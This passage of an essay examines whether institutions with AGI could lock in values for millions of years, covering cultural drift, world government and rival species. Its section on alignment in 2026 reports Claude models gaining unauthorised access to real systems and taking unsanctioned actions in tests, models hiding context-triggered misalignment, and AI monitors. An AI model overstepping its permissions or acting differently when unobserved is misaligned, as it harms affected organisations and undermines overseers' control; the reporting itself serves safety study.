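The remaining dangers are disasters and enemies. Ord put the risk that a natural disaster would cause human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, the chance of such a disaster within a million years would be 63 per cent, so an institution as vulnerable as humanity probably wouldn't last that long. But the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions of the past 100 million years did most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust, which killed plants and the animals that ate them. AI systems running on nuclear power could keep working until the sky cleared, and they would be immune to biological diseases.

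Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could use large numbers of loyal AI systems to defend itself against human enemies. They assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many of these systems as it needs. In the most extreme version, one AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade in the past. Another such decade would reduce the yearly cost per person to between $300 and $15,000.

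They doubt that an institution would need to go this far, since it might only have to control very destructive weapons and unauthorised space travel. Their main doubt about defence is cybersecurity, because if one institution runs everything, a single successful hack might do damage all over the world.

### Why earlier regimes ended

No government has lasted close to a million years, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the usual reasons for this might not apply in future. The table lists the four reasons they discuss.

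| Cause of instability | Example | What AGI could change | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | Little by itself | A world government or a similarly dominant institution exists, and no stronger aliens arrive |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the communist Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and AI-driven medicine might stop human ageing | The rulers remain in power or hand over to AI systems that share their values |
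| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | Research could speed up until little remains to invent | The institution survives until then, or is too far ahead for any invention to help its rivals |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials | These systems are reliably aligned, and the regime is far stronger than the population |

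AGI would remove only part of each cause. It would do the most about ageing, though ageing may matter less than it seems. Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in other ways. But the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

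Foreign intervention depends more on politics than on technology. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad, so foreigners can weaken a regime without invading it. A world government would have no such neighbours. The three writers point out that a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time, so the fact that none has existed so far is weak evidence that none ever will.

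### Would it be brittle?

An institution like this might work well for a million years and then fail badly when it meets something its founders never imagined. In Whitehead and Richerson's model, a long stable period eliminates the individuals who would have noticed a change. An institution that has no rivals and resets its AI systems whenever they start to think differently would deliberately create such a period.

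Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that their institution fixes only its goals and can change how it pursues them, just as people determined never to go hungry can change crops when they need to. If a stored mind understands why the founders banned certain weapons, it can recognise a new weapon that the text doesn't mention, and the institution can keep inventing better ways to detect it.

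One could also argue that rigid institutions would last longer after technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies have been invented. Nobody could then upset an institution with a new weapon or a new way of spreading ideas, so it would have fewer surprises to mishandle. MacAskill adds that advanced AI would predict floods, droughts and epidemics much better than past governments could, and that leaders would make fewer mistakes.

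Technological maturity can't protect an institution that hasn't reached it yet. MacAskill expects AGI to bring an explosion of new technology within years or decades, so a new institution would have to learn fastest in its early years, when it has the least experience of controlling drift.

Moral questions can also arise without any new technology. Suppose the founders require a majority vote of all persons on important decisions. Digital people later become common, and one of them makes a million copies of herself just before an election. The founders' stored minds may never have considered whether each copy should have a vote, and may answer differently depending on which arguments they hear first. To preserve its values, a cautious institution would pick a tolerable answer and avoid the subject from then on. This rigidity would probably keep it safe, but it might never find out what its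 commitment to democracy requires.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the related possibility that enough moral reflection would lead every institution to nearly the same conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values for long.

Flaws that all the copies share are a more serious problem, because voting only helps against independent errors. If nine copies each have a 10 per cent chance of drifting for unrelated reasons, a majority will drift only about once in 1,100 cases. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that some argument would mislead the original design, the same argument may mislead all nine copies, and the vote will be unanimous. Briefing the copies differently helps only if the flaw depends on how the argument is presented. An institution could use several designs as supervisors, but they might share a blind spot if the same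 developers trained them in similar ways.

The most cautious institution would halt all learning, but then it could no longer change how it pursues its goals. It could still last for millions of years on Earth. But the changing Sun will probably kill all complex life in one to two billion years, and is likely to swallow the planet in seven or eight billion. Restarting research to leave Earth would mean breaking a policy the institution had followed for a billion years. The founders could keep research going until they had suitable spacecraft, but they would risk drift in the meantime.

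Halting early would also be dangerous if aliens arrived. A technologically mature institution might meet aliens with more resources, but not with better technology. One that had stopped learning long before might be as badly outmatched as the Moriori. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models in which humanity's descendants probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years, so this danger hardly affects the next few million. After that, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space, which nobody knows. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put every galaxy out of reach except the few dozen nearest. An institution that controlled all of those by then would never meet an outsider again.

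### Millions of years and trillions

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most confident that people with AGI could keep a civilisation on Earth stable for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20 per cent fairly well supported.

They regard the arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution as solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability in AI systems, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift.

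This is a reasonable basis for taking the possibility seriously, but it only weakly supports confidence that an institution could last a trillion years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, an institution would need an average yearly risk of about 1 in 1.4 trillion. No test could reveal a danger that rare, so confidence has to come from understanding the AI systems well enough to rule it out. The claim about millions of years is easier to defend, but it partly relies on complete stagnation, which many founders would not want.

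### Alignment in late 2026

People cannot yet build AI that reliably pursues the goals they intend. One of the most detailed public accounts of the problem is the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

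Anthropic argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in every context would very probably have been noticed. It expects misalignment that appears only in certain contexts to do little harm, but concedes that such misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it thinks. Models may also recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

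The same difficulty with testing applies to the lock-in argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that a system could behave well in every test and badly only when it receives an input the testers can't produce. For instance, the trigger might be the factors of an enormous number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. They suggest supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, or reading its intentions directly from its internal computations.

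In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed only the internal version of the report, and examples omitted from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

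A permanent institution would rely on AI systems able to do everything humans can, so it could not count on limited capabilities to keep them safe. The systems would have to be safe because of their goals, and the evidence for that kind of safety is much weaker.

Incidents during security tests in 2026 show how current models can go wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on separate tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed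 internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Any of these failings would be dangerous in an AI system that enforced a constitution. The four cases also suggest a possible drawback of relying heavily on simulated tests, since a system that expects to be in a simulation may act recklessly when it isn't.

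The search for these cases was an early example of AI supervising AI. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but these left out some others in which models had also reached the internet. The company found a fourth case among those, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding anything else as serious. AI can therefore supervise other AI on a scale that humans could not, but a reviewer from the same family of models may overlook the kinds of mistake it would make itself.

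Progress is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to weaken human control or take over completely. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. AI is also doing more of the work of developing AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from this was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

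How discouraging this is depends on what kind of problem alignment turns out to be. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic could plausibly fix its failings if alignment mainly requires competent, careful work. If the difficulties go much deeper, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't refute the claim that lock-in is feasible, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow a great deal of time and money for solving alignment. An institution with no rivals could spend centuries on it. But it would first have to become dominant, and if it needed AGI to do so, it would be relying on systems it could not yet trust. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if alignment fails, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world, which could also be a form of lock-in, but with values that no human chose.

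### Path-dependence without a permanent regime

Values might persist even if nobody builds a perfectly stable institution. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that people today can predictably affect the very distant future in ways other than preventing extinction, against the objection that later events will cancel out those effects. He thinks constant change in the past is a poor guide to whether change will continue, and compares history to a game of roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

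MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, which gives a variance of 2,500. If events this century move the odds to 80 to 20 either way, the variance falls to 1,600, a reduction of 36 per cent. The future could therefore remain quite open even if his estimate is right. He bases the estimate on his own judgement rather than on a model.

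Several of the mechanisms he describes do not need a world government. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AI to obey it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. People might also make their own beliefs permanent, as when a zealot chooses to become incapable of doubting a religion. Rulers who could design the next generation might not need surveillance, because they could create citizens who would never want to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might design new people and AI systems to share the moral views of the day. Moral progress could then stop, if it depends on newcomers who have not absorbed their elders' opinions.

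Space settlement could also lock in the distribution of power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely, even if everything else about their societies changed. MacAskill thinks such settlement could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to accelerate research, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy.

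MacAskill also argues that rulers can achieve permanence in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95 per cent chance of success, the government has a 60 per cent chance of getting through the first 10 stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 42 per cent chance of getting through 17, or more than a million years.

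However, this works only if the yearly risk of failure keeps falling, by about half at each stage. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk for historical states rose for two centuries and then levelled off, and even in Wand's alternative explanation it stays constant. MacAskill gives many examples of rulers trying to entrench themselves or their beliefs, such as the crusade that helped to wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. These are good evidence that people will try to lock in their power or values, but the evidence that they could succeed for much longer than before depends almost entirely on the new technology.

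In his most hopeful example, he suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very distant future, if their country leads the development of advanced AI and builds its liberal values into the institutions that follow. Those values have lasted about 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", partly because the country's institutions were flexible enough for later generations to reinterpret and amend what the founders wrote.

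Forethought published further work by MacAskill in January 2026, including *Beyond Existential Risk*, written with Guive Assadi, and *AGI and World Government*, written with Rose Hadshar. A world government would remove the foreign rivals that have ended many regimes, but also the neighbours a failing society might learn from.

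## World government, lost variety and cultural drift

Robin Hanson thinks that humanity has already lost most of its cultural variety, even without a world government. He worries mainly that modern culture changes quickly, the opposite of rigidity, and that nothing weeds out the harmful changes. He calls this cultural drift, meaning change, random or not, in norms that selection no longer keeps adaptive.

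### Hanson's four conditions

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on the road only if its speed suits the bends and the driver's reactions. Cultures stay adaptive only if they vary enough, and if those with harmful norms shrink or die out fast enough, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in their own norms. Hanson thinks that cultures now vary less and face weaker selection, while their surroundings and norms change faster.

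| Condition | Three hundred years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one world culture led by elites |
| Selection pressure | Frequent war, famine and disease | Wealth, health and peace, so cultures hardly ever die |
| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than 20 years |
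| Change in norms | Peasants were reluctant to alter their customs | People admire activists who campaign for large changes |

He makes an exception for technology and business methods, which he thinks are improving at a record rate. One firm can try something new, and others can copy it if it works. He worries about norms that people find hard to change alone, such as when to marry or what earns respect.

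Suppose a harmful norm has a 10 per cent chance of taking over any given culture in a century. Among 1,000 separate cultures, about 100 will adopt it, and the other 900 can replace them or show them a better way to live. If everyone belongs to one culture, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone adopts it. The expected harm over the century is the same in both cases, but with 1,000 cultures some people will almost certainly avoid the norm.

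Humanity can therefore adapt even if every culture in it is rigid. The peasants in Hanson's account seldom reformed their customs, but some of their cultures spread while others vanished. This kind of selection can be terrible for the people whose culture vanishes, as it was for the Moriori when they were conquered.

Hanson's main evidence that culture has gone wrong is falling fertility. If women have 1.5 children on average, and 2.1 would keep the population steady, each generation is about 71 per cent as large as the one before. After four generations, about a quarter of the population is left. He finds it plausible that drift also explains rising mental illness, drug addiction and overcomplicated laws. Some of the drift may have a direction, since Hanson suspects that people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less work, war and religion.

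Low fertility is a handicap in natural selection, so it is a sensible place to look for maladaptive norms, but it can't show that lost variety is the cause. Contraception, longer education and the cost of raising children might have reduced fertility even in a world of many separate cultures. Hanson doesn't say how much variety or selection is enough, so nobody can check how far the world has fallen short.

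### The Amish forecast

If present trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to slow to a stop. Meanwhile, insular religious groups with large families would keep growing until they dominated the world. His examples are the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, and the Amish, a Christian group in North America whose rules forbid cars and many other modern conveniences.

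According to MercatorNet's *One group of Americans has the highest fertility in the world*, the Amish population doubled every 19.63 years on average over the last century. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* gives figures that imply even faster growth, from about 5,000 people in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though many members leave. UnHerd calculates that another century of doubling would produce eight million Amish, and two centuries would produce an Amish majority in the United States. At the same rate, the Amish would match the world's present population in about 300 years.

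This forecast supports the hypothesis that societies need norms they don't easily give up. The Amish have kept their culture by staying apart from others, and they shun members who break the rules, though communities apply those rules differently. Hanson doesn't expect their success to solve the problem. He expects that once the heirs of today's civilisation had become rich and peaceful, they would create their own world culture, which would drift too.

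Hanson has conceded that the projection is naive, though he considers it more likely than any other equally specific scenario. It depends heavily on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay in the group. Assuming 25-year generations, a group doubles about every 18 years if couples have six children and 85 per cent stay, but only every 95 years if they have four and 60 per cent stay. A group that spread beyond cheap farmland, or had to run a modern state, might easily move from the first case to the second.

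### Objections to the drift argument

In a 2024 talk, Hanson said that humanity would not go extinct, but would go through centuries of decline and lose much of its liberality. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that it is not obvious why this is a problem, since selection would be working as it should if the Amish replaced modern liberal societies. The losses would matter mainly to people who already value what modern culture provides. Hanson replied that this is his point. People value things about their culture that a very different one would discard, just as Romans who liked their own culture had reason to resist its replacement by Christianity.

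The danger Hanson describes is therefore mostly to values and political order, not to the survival of the species. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay, finds his reasoning suspiciously circular. He wants to protect parts of modern culture from natural selection, but in his account, the culture is in danger because it escaped selection. Hanson answers that a culture that dies out can't achieve any of its other goals. People who want their values to last may therefore have to give up some of them to keep the rest.

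According to the same essay, the predicted fall in innovation is the weakest part of the argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas. Charles Jones, the economist who developed one of these models, says its results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the modern study of cultural evolution, think universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but considers 10 billion plenty. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

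Hanson accepted that the economy could keep growing if cheap human-level AI arrived before the decline had gone too far, but doubted it would come within the 50 to 100 years he thought were left. That doubt looks much less justified now that AI does a growing share of AI development. However, AI would not necessarily correct bad norms. Hanson thinks AI systems would add to the selection pressure on cultures only if they were free to develop cultures of their own.

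Bryan Caplan seems more optimistic. A reader commenting on *Hanson-Caplan*, a conversation between the two economists that Caplan published in 2026, says Caplan thinks modern Western culture is winning because it is better. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because people may gladly join a culture that makes them rich and free, and that culture may still have too few children to last.

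A government that notices a harmful norm can also try to change it before anyone dies of it, rather than leaving the correction to selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reviews the possible remedies and finds each one blocked. Children from small experimental communities tend to join the wider culture unless the community is very insular, and most people hate cults. Governments have a poor record of redesigning culture. Hanson says that dividing the world into isolated groups would slow innovation, and that reviving war, poverty and disease would have obvious costs.

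He has suggested that a large group could adopt a measurable goal, such as the date by which a million people live in space, and treat it as sacred. The group would then choose its policies by futarchy, a system in which betting markets predict which policies would best serve the goal. Like the institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, it would keep its goal fixed while changing how it pursued it. This arrangement would protect the group only if the goal was incompatible with decline.

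### Do language models narrow the variety of ideas?

A technology that makes people think alike would also reduce variety. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether chatbots do this. Companies train chatbots on what people write and which answers they prefer. Users may adopt some of a chatbot's opinions and repeat them, and the company then trains the next version on what those users write and prefer. Qiu and colleagues define "lock-in" as a state in which some beliefs have become dominant and persistent and the alternatives have almost disappeared.

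In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. The users keep taking imperfect measurements and telling the system what they currently believe. It combines their beliefs and sends back the result, which they mistake for independent evidence. Each user therefore counts their own opinion twice, and passes on the extra confidence in the next round. The group becomes permanently wrong if

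(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1,

where *λ*₁ is how much weight the AI system gives each user's belief and *λ*₂ is how much weight each user gives the system's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

Above this threshold, confidence grows exponentially while the measurements add new evidence only at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything the users could discover later. At or below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, the group crosses the threshold if both weights are slightly above 0.1. But in the model nobody ever notices the double counting, and there is no fact-checking or learning by the AI system from other sources. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger.

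They next simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, each playing a person with an opinion. Another copy played an expert who secretly got its views from the group. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as the claim that population decline is good for future generations. The group converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four. This shows how language models influence one another, but people might be more stubborn.

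The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted millions of concepts from these conversations and focused on the 2.5 per cent most related to morality, politics or religion. They measured the variety of concepts in users' own messages. Over the year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

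A second test looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer model version. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on that date suggests that the new version had an effect. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches that could be examined. A further analysis followed heavy users individually, to check that the result didn't come from a change in who was using the site. The estimated effect of an update was negative on all six measures of variety, but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, it narrowly missed significance.

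Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety dropped. A new version of a chatbot might change how people use it even if the company hadn't trained it on recent conversations, so the bends don't establish that a feedback loop exists. Messages can also become less varied without beliefs doing so, since someone may stop asking a chatbot about religion and remain just as religious.

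They called for randomised experiments with people, and others have since run some. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about a dilemma. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed AI-generated response. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. These experiments test only one half of the loop, the influence of models on people.

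Models also tend to entrench their own opinions. An unbiased reasoner's starting opinion should not predict which way it will change its mind. *Martingale Score* (2025) reports that models usually moved further in the direction of their starting opinion in 51 of 54 tests where they reasoned step by step. The stronger this tendency, the less accurate their forecasts were.

Consulting several models may not help much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a test in which researchers gave about 100 scientific papers to 12 leading models from four companies and asked for new hypotheses. The answers were so similar that asking several models added little to asking one repeatedly. Researchers are still debating how alike models are in general, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence.

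However, the narrowing is not inevitable. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models produced more varied ideas when told to answer as different ordinary people. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas were as varied as those from humans. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) mentions an experiment in which groups rewrote stories. Groups of only AI systems lost variety, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and variety. Models may therefore reduce variety most where people stop contributing their own ideas.

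### Would a world government rot?

Hanson's single world culture already works partly like a government. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he notes that countries have adopted similar policies on medicine, finance, nuclear power and much else, partly because policymakers are reluctant to depart from a global consensus. He accepts that an actual world government could prevent wars and deal with problems such as climate change, but it could also entrench itself, and a single failure could affect the whole world. He adds rot to these familiar dangers, meaning the gradual loss of flexibility that he also expects of his imagined alien government.

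The mechanism is clearest in software. Programmers change a large program piecemeal to add features or adapt it to new hardware. These changes make once-separate parts of the program depend on one another, so each later change takes more work. Suppose altering one part has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each part that depends on it. With two dependent parts, the change will break nothing 90 per cent of the time. With 40, that falls to 13 per cent. Programmers can reorganise the code to make it flexible again for a while, but eventually they almost always discard it and write a new program.

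Hanson sees the same pattern in law, where systems become more complex and harder to change, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. By contrast, the living world as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, and so do industries with many competing firms. Hanson leaves open which group a world government would belong to, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot.

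The comparison with software supports the idea that a world government would get harder to reform. Its tax, trade and defence rules would refer to one another, and officials would keep amending them. Companies can replace an old program by writing a new one while the old one is still running, but a world government would have no working alternative beside it unless it let regions experiment with different systems.

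Firms are a weaker comparison. Their risk of disappearing hardly depends on their age, and they may grow more slowly as they age because they have already reached most of their customers. A world government wouldn't need to grow. Empires are no stronger a comparison, since researchers disagree about whether states age, and a world government would have no neighbours to conquer it.

Most of these examples show that old systems perform worse and that competitors then replace them. Without competitors, poor performance might continue. Rot would make a world government brittle if conditions kept changing, but in an unchanging world the government might govern badly for a very long time.

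### A government that no longer needs to adapt

Hanson now considers such a government the likeliest barrier between humanity and the stars. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he asks why nobody has seen signs of an advanced civilisation anywhere else, although the visible universe has about 10²⁴ planets. He calls everything that prevents dead matter from developing into a visible civilisation the great filter, and thinks a substantial part of it still lies ahead. He describes four possible endings for civilisation on Earth:

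- Settlers leave freely for other stars, and their cultures become varied enough for healthy cultural evolution to resume. Their descendants might later return and contest control of Earth.
- A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
- Settlers leave but remain under Earth's permanent control, which Hanson considers extremely hard to achieve.
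- An increasingly entrenched world government stops anyone from leaving.

He thinks the last of these accounts for most of the remaining filter. Once innovation has ended, the government would only have to keep its existing abilities and its control of Earth, which would not require it to be flexible.

This argument and his warning about rot mostly apply to different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the software example, rot comes from repeated changes to suit new conditions. After technological maturity, a government would have much less to adapt to, so one that survived until then might stop rotting.

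Hanson also allows for world governments that fail. He thinks that our civilisation may fall to drift and rot, but that its successors would probably move towards world government too. Suppose each civilisation has a 4 per cent chance of producing a permanent government that bans settlement, a 1 per cent chance of settling other stars freely, and a 95 per cent chance of collapsing and being followed by another. If this cycle continues long enough, it ends in a ban 80 per cent of the time. A permanent world government can therefore be the most likely outcome even if most world governments fail.

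Hanson's two arguments are therefore compatible, but cultural drift could still end the ban, because it doesn't depend on new technology. A single world culture without rivals would have little variety and almost no selection pressure, so by Hanson's own reasoning its norms should keep changing and might one day favour settlement. One successful expedition might be enough to end the ban for good. For a government to have an even chance of keeping everyone on Earth for half a billion years, its average yearly risk of failure could be no higher than about 1 in 720 million. The barrier is plausible only if something also keeps the government's values stable, such as the stored minds and AI supervisors that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose.

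### Choosing the future or competing for it

Whereas Hanson fears too little selection, Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers what could happen with a great deal of it. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is a past example. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

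People might one day create digital minds that can be copied and modified. If competition between them were uncontrolled, the hardest-working minds could multiply until they had replaced the rest. The surviving minds might lose any trait that didn't help them compete, possibly including consciousness, in which case civilisation would survive but no longer serve anything its founders valued.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

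- A world government bans practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Separate states or groups coordinate strongly enough to restrain themselves.
- Defence becomes so much easier than attack that a society can safely ignore its competitors, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could before ships reached them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability must be at least

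P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have also failed. Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. Someone who thinks each condition has a 70 per cent chance of arising when the earlier ones have failed would get 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. With chances of 50 per cent, the result is 12.5 per cent. The chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses control to AI reduces these figures. The calculation is a true lower bound only if competition always leads somewhere unwanted, which is debatable, since people might like some of the results.

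Hanson and Assadi agree that selection is unusually weak today. Assadi suggests that this may be temporary. Technology now changes too fast for the institutions best suited to one stage to spread everywhere before the next stage begins. If invention slows, the best-suited institutions will have time to spread. A society could therefore suffer first from drift and later from competition, and a norm that protected it from one might expose it to the other. Large families, for example, would help a culture survive the decline Hanson describes, but might later return its members to bare subsistence.

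A world government could prevent harmful competition, but Assadi warns that it might become a global tyranny, and cites Hanson on the risk of rot. He also quotes Caplan's argument that such a regime would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely. "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that requires officials to identify dangerous changes.

Assadi thinks coordination between separate states may be more promising. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing without any outside authority. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places and had a reason to watch for cheats. States could in principle agree to restrain a few dangerous kinds of competition in a similar way while remaining free to differ in everything else. That would preserve much of the variety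 Hanson wants, but the states would need to detect and stop cheating.

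## A permanent ban on rival species, and rules for revising it

The ancient civilisation with an absolute ban on rival species avoids dangerous competition by allowing no competitors. Whenever it finds a species that could one day match it, it must destroy that species or stop it from developing.

This exact case is invented, but writers have discussed parts of it. Hanson imagines an alien government that enforces a similar ban on its own colonists. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes the Berserker hypothesis, in which a civilisation sends out probes to neutralise potentially hostile civilisations in advance. The hypothesis would explain why astronomers see no signs of aliens, but it leaves open whether the attackers could ever change their policy.

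The closest real proposal is a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes, which Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) drafted in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, partly because these might produce a new human species. They predicted that its members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, while ordinary humans might kill them first out of fear. The draft forbids reservations, which exempt a country from part of a treaty, and has no article on amendment or expiry. The ban is still not absolute, because countries that sign a treaty can normally agree to amend it.

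### Why adopt such a law?

The main argument for the ban is that admitting a rival may be irreversible. A civilisation can later release a harmless species it has confined, but it may be unable to contain a dangerous one once it is free. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes a similar point about weapons that could cause civilisation to collapse, which many groups would agree must never be used even once. This argument supports confinement much better than extermination, which is also irreversible.

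A rival could also become dangerous quickly. Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about 10,000 years, a short time for a civilisation that has lasted millions. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, calculates that a one-tonne spacecraft moving at three-quarters of the speed of light would hit a planet with the energy of 11 billion tons of TNT, and puts the world's entire nuclear arsenal at 6.5 billion tons. A species with such ships could destroy a planet by accident, so good intentions would not make it safe.

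One argument against exceptions is that officials make mistakes. Suppose a council decides which species to admit, and has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly admitting each dangerous one. After judging 100 dangerous species, it has a 63 per cent chance of having admitted at least one. Each admission also gives the next applicant a precedent to cite. If officials cannot grant exceptions, nobody can get one by bribing or threatening them.

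These are good reasons for a strict law, but they justify a law that can never be revised only if later generations are more likely to make a fatal mistake by changing it than its founders were by writing it.

### A rival out of reach

A civilisation can enforce the ban only where it can find and reach other species. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) examines this problem for the opposite rule, a galaxy-wide agreement to leave young civilisations alone. Such a rule can hold only if there is a single civilisation within contact range, or if all the civilisations within range have accepted the same treaty. Each civilisation must also pass the rule on to the next without a break. A ban on rivals has the same weakness, since a species that develops beyond the civilisation's reach might already be too strong to fight when they meet.

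Distance also makes it hard to tell how strong a rival is. Korhonen considers a galaxy with a million evenly spaced civilisations, which he regards as a highly optimistic estimate. They would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its ships would need at least another 200 years to arrive. Four centuries ago, human armies fought with muskets. A fleet sent against a species seen at that stage could arrive to find nuclear weapons and spacecraft.

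### A war that could have been avoided

Even against a weaker species, an attack could be a bad gamble. Korhonen argues that an attacker escapes retaliation only if it identifies every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and has no other civilisation willing to punish it. If each of these has probability *p*, given the ones before it, the chance of a counterattack is

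1 − *p*⁴.

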